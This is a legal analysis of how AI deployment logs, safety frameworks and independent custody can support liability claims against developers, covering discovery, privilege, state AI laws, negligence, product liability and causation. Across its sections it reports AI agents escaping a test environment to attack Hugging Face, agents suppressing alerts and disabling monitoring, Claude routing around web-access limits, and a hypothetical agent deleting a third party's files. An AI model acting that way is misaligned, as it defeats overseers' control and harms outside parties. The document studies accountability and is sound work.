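If the developer does not disclose what Article 9 requires, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the agent broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. Unlike Rule 37(e), the presumption for nondisclosure does not require proof of intent.

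The words "at its disposal" will probably cause disputes. A developer might reply that it has no log for 10 June. The custodian's label and hash would show that the developer once had one, and the developer would have to explain what happened to it. National courts will have to decide whether a log that the developer deleted before anyone complained was still "at its disposal". If it wasn't, the claimant may have to rely on the provision about excessive difficulty. Article 9 also requires disclosure only from the parties, so she would need national procedural law to get anything from the custodian.

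### Getting records from somebody else

In an American lawsuit, a party must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Federal courts disagree about what "control" means. In California and the other western states, control means a legal right to obtain the document on demand. In New York, the practical ability to get it may be enough. If the custody contract lets the developer retrieve its deposits, the company can demand them from the developer under either test. If the contract forbids retrieval, which is safer for the evidence, the company will probably have to subpoena the custodian under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

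A subpoena requires a pending lawsuit, so the company has to sue before it can see the log. The custodian can object that the demand is too burdensome, and the developer can ask the judge to protect its trade secrets, for example by letting only lawyers and experts read the log. Under the encrypted design, three of the five keyholders must also cooperate. Disputes about a subpoena normally start in the district where the recipient must comply, so if keyholders in three districts resist, three judges could have to rule. The custody contract should require every keyholder to obey an order from the court that hears the case. A keyholder abroad may be beyond the reach of a subpoena, and a request through a foreign court can take many months.

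### Privilege

Legal privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential, does not cover the gateway log. The recorder made the log in the ordinary course of business, and telling a lawyer about a fact does not make the fact privileged. Developers therefore need not worry about losing privilege over the log by sharing it with a custodian or an auditor.

The risk is greater for the messages that followed, such as an engineer's email asking the company's lawyers about the outage. Showing such an email to an outsider usually waives the privilege, even if the outsider promises confidentiality. American law protects *work product*, meaning material prepared for litigation, more strongly. Disclosure normally waives that protection only if the material goes to an opponent or somebody likely to pass it to one.

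In two appeals court decisions, whether sharing documents waived their legal protection depended largely on who received them. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), Dow Chemical had shared lawyers' analysis of a tax dispute with its auditor. The court held that this did not waive work-product protection, because the auditor was not Dow's opponent and was expected to keep the material confidential. In *United States v. MIT* (1997), the university had given legal bills and minutes to a government audit agency. The court found that it had waived both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection, partly because the agency was a potential opponent. An AI auditor that has to report violations to a state regulator might fall somewhere between Dow's auditor and the government agency.

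A clause in the custody contract saying that a deposit does not waive privilege would bind only the developer and the custodian. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, even an agreement between the parties to a federal lawsuit binds only those parties unless the judge incorporates it into an order. The developer should therefore keep privileged emails out of any full-copy deposit, much as Anthropic kept privileged material from METR.

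The developer could still deposit sealed hashes of its privileged documents, which reveal nothing about the contents and so should not waive privilege. The labels might matter, though. Lawyers who withhold a document normally have to disclose its date, author and general subject anyway. Suppose a deposit from 11 June is labeled "memo to counsel, filter outage". The damaged company would probably never read the memo, but it could argue that the developer expected a lawsuit by that date and so had a duty to keep the log it deleted on 10 July.

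## Which liability claims the records can support

Suppose the judge has admitted the log and the jury believes all of it. The developer promised to run the filter on every deployment, the filter was off from 12:00 to 18:00, and at 14:20 an agent deleted 1,912 files on the damaged company's servers. The company still needs a legal claim that these facts support, and the law limits who may bring each kind of claim. Where state laws differ, the table assumes California law.

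| Claim | Who may sue | What the records can prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a published framework (state AI laws) | The state's Attorney General | The promise and the breach | What an ambiguous promise meant |
| Deceptive statement (consumer law) | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), states, and some people who lost money | What the developer said, and the facts at the time | Whether the statement mattered to customers; usually reliance, in a private claim |
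| Securities fraud | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The same, and part of what the developer knew | Intent and the investors' loss |
| Breach of contract | The parties and intended beneficiaries | The breach | Whether the promise was part of the contract |
| Negligence | Anyone harmed to whom the developer owed care | The lapse and any warnings | Whether the lapse was unreasonable and caused the harm |
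| Product liability | Injured users and bystanders | A departure from the intended design | Whether the agent is a product, and causation |

### False and deceptive statements

The records best fit claims under the state AI laws. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if nobody is harmed. The state would need little more than version 3 of the framework and the log entry showing the filter's status. But only the Attorney General can sue, and the damaged company would receive none of the money.

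New York's Attorney General will enforce that state's law from 2027. In Illinois, where the framework duty starts in 2028, the General Assembly's engrossed bill caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the bill creates no private right of action. But it leaves existing rights and remedies in place, so an injured company could still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

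SB 53 also bars developers from making misleading statements about their compliance (Fortune, 2026). A broken promise is not necessarily a false statement. If the developer meant to run the filter when it published version 3 in March, the promise was honest. But if it announced on 11 June that the filter had never been off, the log would prove the announcement false. The Illinois bill excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The 13:05 alert would make that excuse harder to believe, particularly if the person who approved the announcement had read the alert.

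Federal consumer law applies more broadly, because the FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the claim or lost money. In 2012 it sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole guests' payment data, alleging that Wyndham lacked the security measures its website described. Wyndham settled in 2015. A developer could face the same kind of case if its safety framework described a filter as always on when it wasn't, but private parties cannot sue under this law.

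California's Unfair Competition Law allows some private suits. The California Attorney General's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI explains that the law is deliberately broad and covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice and, in a deception claim, must normally have relied on the false statement. The damaged company had never read version 3. Even if it won, it could not recover damages. It could obtain only an injunction or the return of money the developer had taken from it, and the developer had taken none.

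Four nonprofits are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems, and they ask only for an injunction. They will probably have to show that they spent money responding to the practices they complain about. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that such spending can be the loss an organisation needs to sue under this law. Deployment records would not help the nonprofits prove what they spent.

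Customers can show reliance more easily because they dealt with the company they are suing. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes a user who says OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's ability to give reliable legal advice, and that he used defective confidentiality agreements as a result.

Investors may also rely on safety statements. To win a fraud claim under federal securities law, they must prove that a statement about something important was false, that the defendant intended to deceive or was severely reckless, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money as a result. In 2024 a federal judge let the SEC pursue the software company SolarWinds over a security statement on its website. The SEC alleged that internal records contradicted the statement's description of the company's controls. The judge dismissed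 claims based on vaguer promotional statements. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before trial.

Securities law will matter more as AI developers sell shares to the public. By November 2026, Anthropic had filed an amended registration statement, the document that describes a company to prospective investors. Investors who buy shares under a registration statement with a material falsehood generally do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. If our developer had written in such a document that every agent runs behind a filter, an earlier log showing regular filter outages could help investors prove the statement false and recover large damages.

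### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by AI agents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies. The main example is the attack on Hugging Face in July.

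| What California alleges | What OpenAI has acknowledged or replied | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days | It has acknowledged that its AI escaped a test environment and broke in | Both companies' network logs |
| Its assurances about controlled testing were misleading | It says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found | Dated copies of the assurances, and the test environment's settings |
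| It ignored or missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped | It has acknowledged gaps in its monitoring | Alerts, and who opened them |
| It lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | California says OpenAI gave it this figure | The record of each incident |
| It obstructed the state's investigation | It says it has engaged constructively | The subpoenas and everything OpenAI sent in reply |

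No court has ruled on any of these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80 cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, but the figure is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

California's difficulty in getting records from OpenAI is a good argument for independent custody. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced a formal demand for evidence at the end of September. The office alleges that by mid-November OpenAI had supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If a custodian had held the test logs, the state could have demanded them there, but it would still have needed OpenAI's emails to learn who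 had seen the warnings.

A custodian's logs might also have had gaps. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to California, OpenAI had found internal agents able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Such an agent might also disable a recorder, so the recorder should run where the agent has no permissions.

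The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. But a court may count misleading communications instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, over pelvic mesh implants. Dated copies of every safety statement, with evidence of how many people received each one, could therefore affect the penalty more than the agents' logs.

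The public nuisance claim does not require a false statement. California argues that unsafe testing threatens so many businesses and internet users that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. Records of repeated escapes would help prove the danger, but the court must still decide whether the interference with the public is substantial and unreasonable. NPR reports that the state is also seeking damages, though the complaint's title does not mention them. Hugging Face would probably have to sue to recover its own losses.

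### The FTC's demands

The FTC is at an earlier stage. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

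The FTC has demanded marketing materials as well as incident records, which lets it compare what the companies told customers with what happened. It also plans to subpoena other organisations, so a custodian could expect demands in similar investigations. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks, but that is his view of what the law should do. The demands are not formal accusations, and the investigation has not established that either company broke the law.

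### Breach of contract

The damaged company has no contract with our developer. It could sue under the customer's contract only if a motivating purpose of that contract was to help companies like it, which would be unusual for a coding service.

The customer has a better claim if its contract incorporates the safety framework. It could then use the log to prove the breach and try to recover whatever it had to pay the damaged company. The customer would also need to prove which version of the framework applied, because a contract might refer to the framework as it stood at signing or as the developer later amended it. Many software contracts cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid, so the customer might recover little even for a clear breach.

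A government can turn a safety promise into a binding agreement. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), California obtained security commitments when it cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The committee's minutes would help establish whether OpenAI kept this promise. A company injured by one of OpenAI's agents would probably have no right to enforce the agreement.

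### A promise as evidence of reasonable care

Negligence is the damaged company's most promising claim because it does not require a contract or a false statement. The company has to prove that the developer owed it reasonable care, failed to take that care and thereby caused its loss. People who create a risk of physical harm generally owe care to strangers as well as customers.

The developer may argue that nobody suffered physical harm. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, and it is unclear whether deleted files count as physical harm. In a 2003 insurance dispute, a California appeals court held that losing a database without damage to the storage equipment was not a "direct physical loss". That decision interpreted an insurance policy, so it does not settle a negligence claim. Still, the company's claim would be stronger with evidence of damage to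 its servers as well as its data.

Version 3 can help prove what reasonable care required. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), California's Supreme Court held that an employer's safety rules can be evidence of due care. By promising a filter, our developer also showed that it foresaw that agents might contact outside servers and that it considered a filter practical. The jury could still decide that a reasonable developer would not have needed one.

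The waiver and the alert may damage the developer's case more than the promise does. The waiver had expired at 12:30, and the developer left the agent running for 75 minutes after the alert. A jury could find this careless without deciding what "every deployment" meant.

The company probably can't use the breach of SB 53 as automatic proof of negligence in the loss of 1,912 files. California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, but SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

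### A promise as a duty

A promise can create a new duty. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse went dark. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard had no obligation to provide the light, but once it had done so and led sailors to rely on it, the Coast Guard had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn that it was out.

The developer's filter resembles the lighthouse, except that the damaged company did not know it existed. Under the rule California courts follow, a company that undertakes to protect others can be liable to a third party for physical harm caused by its carelessness in one of three situations:

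- its carelessness increased the risk;
- it had taken over a duty that somebody else owed the injured party;
- somebody relied on its protection, and the harm resulted.

Switching the filter off may not count as increasing the risk, since courts often compare the danger with what it would have been if nobody had offered protection. But the injured party doesn't have to be the one who relied on the filter. If the customer read version 3 and therefore decided not to install its own filter, the damaged company could base its claim on the customer's reliance. Evidence of that reliance would be in the customer's emails or purchasing records, or in testimony from the person who made the decision, rather than in the framework or the gateway log.

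### Does this punish companies for promising more?

If a rival developer had promised only to "manage network risks appropriately", its lawyers would have much less to explain after the same accident. If courts treat every ambitious promise as a legal minimum, developers will make fewer of them and may stop writing down their internal goals.

New York courts partly avoid this problem by refusing to base liability on an internal rule that requires more than ordinary care. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman sued after another patron fell on her at the opera house, and the state's highest court would not let her base her claim on the opera's stricter internal rules for ushers. Under that approach, our developer would not be negligent merely because it had promised a perfect filter and delivered a very good one. However, the approach does not protect a developer that told customers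 it would provide the extra safeguard and led them to rely on it.

The rival is also more exposed to liability than it seems. If most developers use filters, their frameworks are evidence that a reasonable developer would use one too. Courts can also find an entire industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. A developer that keeps a demanding promise can also use its records to defend itself.

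These replies reduce but do not remove the penalty for promising more, because a precise promise still gives a claimant something simple to show a jury. It would be better for careful, documented compliance to count in the developer's favour without ending the case. California eventually adopted roughly that position for audits.

### How SB 813 changed

The March 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, its certification would have been a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), objected that immunity weakens the incentive to be careful and makes injured people absorb losses they are not responsible for.

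The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers and estimated that only a handful of organisations were qualified. The state's Attorney General would have had to designate at least one certifier but could not have changed that certifier's plan. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the draft.

The version signed on 9 September 2026 grants no immunity. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) instead requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable.

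Under the 2025 draft, our developer could have defeated the claim by showing that the agent held a certificate on 10 June, however damaging the log was. Under the signed law, the jury could weigh a favourable audit from May against the waiver, the alert and entry 48,213. The signed law is therefore much better for injured people than the draft.

The signed law is probably better for developers than having no clause at all, because it makes the fact that an audit took place relevant but does not give a missing audit the same status. A developer can commission an audit and use it to show the jury that it took precautions. But if the auditor had warned in May that staff often left the filter off after maintenance, the report would help to prove that the developer knew about the problem.

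### Product liability

Under strict product liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Product claims usually concern a dangerous design, an inadequate warning, or an item that departs from its intended design. California allows bystanders as well as buyers to sue.

If a filter that should always be on is off, that looks like a departure from the intended design. Version 3 helps to establish the design and the log shows the departure, so these two records address both parts of the claim. The developer would reply that engineers temporarily changed a service's settings, which is different from selling a defective machine.

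American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The case later settled. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs' case against OpenAI includes a strict liability claim, along with claims for deceptive practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The EU directive, by contrast, expressly covers software.

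A claimant who gets past this question still has to prove that the defect caused the damage.

### Would the filter have prevented the harm?

The log shows that the agent sent a delete command to an address outside the approved list while the filter was off. A working filter should have blocked that connection, but the agent might then have reached the servers another way, such as through an approved website that forwards requests. This is plausible because Anthropic's October review found Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-access tool.

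An expert could test it by replaying the episode in a copy of the original environment. Suppose that the agent deletes the files in 90 of 100 replays with the filter off and 18 of 100 with it on. If the filter never makes deletion more likely, the chance that it would have prevented this deletion is

(90 − 18) / 90 = 80%

The company only has to show that prevention was more likely than not, so 80% would be enough. If the agent still deletes the files in 63 replays with the filter on, the chance falls to 30%, and the company would probably lose on this point. The answer also depends on how closely the test copies the real servers. The developer's records contain nothing about those servers, so the damaged company should preserve an image of the servers' disks and settings before repairing them.

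The developer may not want to argue that its agent would have evaded the filter. If that is true, the promised safeguard was weak, and the company could ask why the developer advertised it. The argument might defeat causation in one claim but help prove a design defect in another.

Other people's conduct complicates causation further. The customer may have given a careless instruction, and the damaged company may have left its server without a password. Neither mistake would necessarily excuse the developer, because a filter is partly meant to guard against such mistakes. But a jury could divide the blame, and the developer's log may contain very little evidence of what the other two did.

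### Audita and the division of responsibility

Audita, the system for factory robots in which rival companies hold the same root, is also meant to calculate who was responsible for an accident. In Du and Chen's August 2026 paper, every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. Investigators define the harmful outcome and trace the messages that led to it. Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, then checks which of the remaining actions or failures to act would have changed the outcome if they had been different.

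It grades each cause as

responsibility = 1 / (number of events in the cause + number of other events held fixed)

If two robots each send a command that would have caused the accident alone, both commands have to change to prevent it. With nothing else held fixed, each robot gets a grade of ½. In the filter example, if the agent had no other route, either stopping its command or restoring the filter would have prevented the harm, so the agent and the duty manager would both get a grade of 1. The grades need not add up to 1, so a court could not use them directly as shares of the damages.

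Audita separately checks whether each participant broke a registered duty. A robot that faithfully passes on a bad command can be a cause without being at fault, and a supervisor can be at fault for breaking a rule even if doing so didn't affect the outcome. Du and Chen arrange the results under the elements of negligence (duty, breach, causation and harm) and offer them as evidence for courts to consider.

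Audita's guarantees require secure signing keys, fully recorded communication, and a system that investigators can rerun exactly. Commercial AI services usually can't be rerun exactly, and for those that can't, Audita can offer only statistical evidence.

Du and Chen tested Audita on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, with faults deliberately introduced. They measured how far each method's grades of responsibility were from the correct ones, with zero being perfect. A language model asked to name the culprit had an average error of 0.589. The best existing method had an error of 0.223, and Audita had an error of 0.159 without seeing the correct answers to the problems. In 138 of 145 harmful incidents, a model that solved the problem and the one that combined the answers were jointly responsible, so naming a single culprit would usually have been wrong.

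Audita was also tested on simulated robot accidents with structures based on 42 public accident records. It graded every structure perfectly and assigned no blame in 300 accidents that had no culprit. Language models named somebody every time, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none". The correct answers used the same theory of responsibility as Audita. The perfect scores therefore show only that the program applies the theory correctly, and a jury might not accept the theory.

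Other results are more worrying for a court. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita missed 15.7% of the responsibility, though it did not assign that share to anyone else. On 184 ordinary logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, slightly worse than the language models it was compared with. Changing only the duties, and not the facts, changed the finding of fault in 69.8% of cases, so the precise wording of a developer's commitments may matter as much as the precision of the logs.

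Audita also assumes that investigators know which agent sent each message. The Hugging Face attack allegedly involved about 700 agents, and a victim may see only network addresses. If one developer ran all the agents, the victim may not need to know which one sent a message. Identifying the agent becomes important when a customer runs its own copy or when agents from two developers reach the same server.

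The law sometimes helps a plaintiff who cannot prove which of two careless parties caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly and one of them hit the plaintiff. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury. The damaged company could try the same argument against two developers, but it would have to show that both had been careless. Signed requests that identify the model, the account and the company operating the agent would be much better evidence.

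### How the filter case ends

The damaged company would probably get its negligence claim to a jury. It can prove the promise, the six-hour gap, the warning at 13:05 and the command at 14:20, and it can confirm the connection from its own server log. Its contract claim would fail, and it could not recover the cost of its servers under the consumer laws. The Attorney General could separately seek up to $1 million for the breach of the framework.

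The records do not show that the filter would have stopped the agent, so the result may depend on the replay. They also cannot show that the company relied on the promise, because it did not. Reliance matters less for ordinary negligence, where version 3 is evidence of what the developer knew and considered practical. For the voluntary-duty claim, the company needs the customer to testify that it relied on the filter.

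Suppose the repairs cost $400,000, and the jury assigns half the blame to the developer, a quarter to the customer and a quarter to the company for its poor security. California law would reduce the award by the company's share, to $300,000. The company could collect all of it from the developer, which could then seek $100,000 from the customer. If the jury instead decided that the agent would probably have evaded the filter, the company could lose even though every record was genuine.

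### Conditions for a record to support a claim

A record is likely to support a claim against a developer if:

- An outsider can prove which wording of the commitment applied at the time, including its exceptions.
- The commitment covered the system that caused the harm.
- The developer deposited the record, or its hash, before it had a reason to change it.
- The record contains a test of whether the safeguard worked, rather than a copy of its intended setting.
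- It connects the action to a particular model and account, and to the company responsible for them.
- A source outside the developer's control confirms the important events.
- The claimant can obtain the contents and find a witness who can explain them.
- Other evidence shows that a working safeguard would probably have prevented the harm.
- The law lets this claimant sue, and the claimant can prove reliance if the claim requires it.
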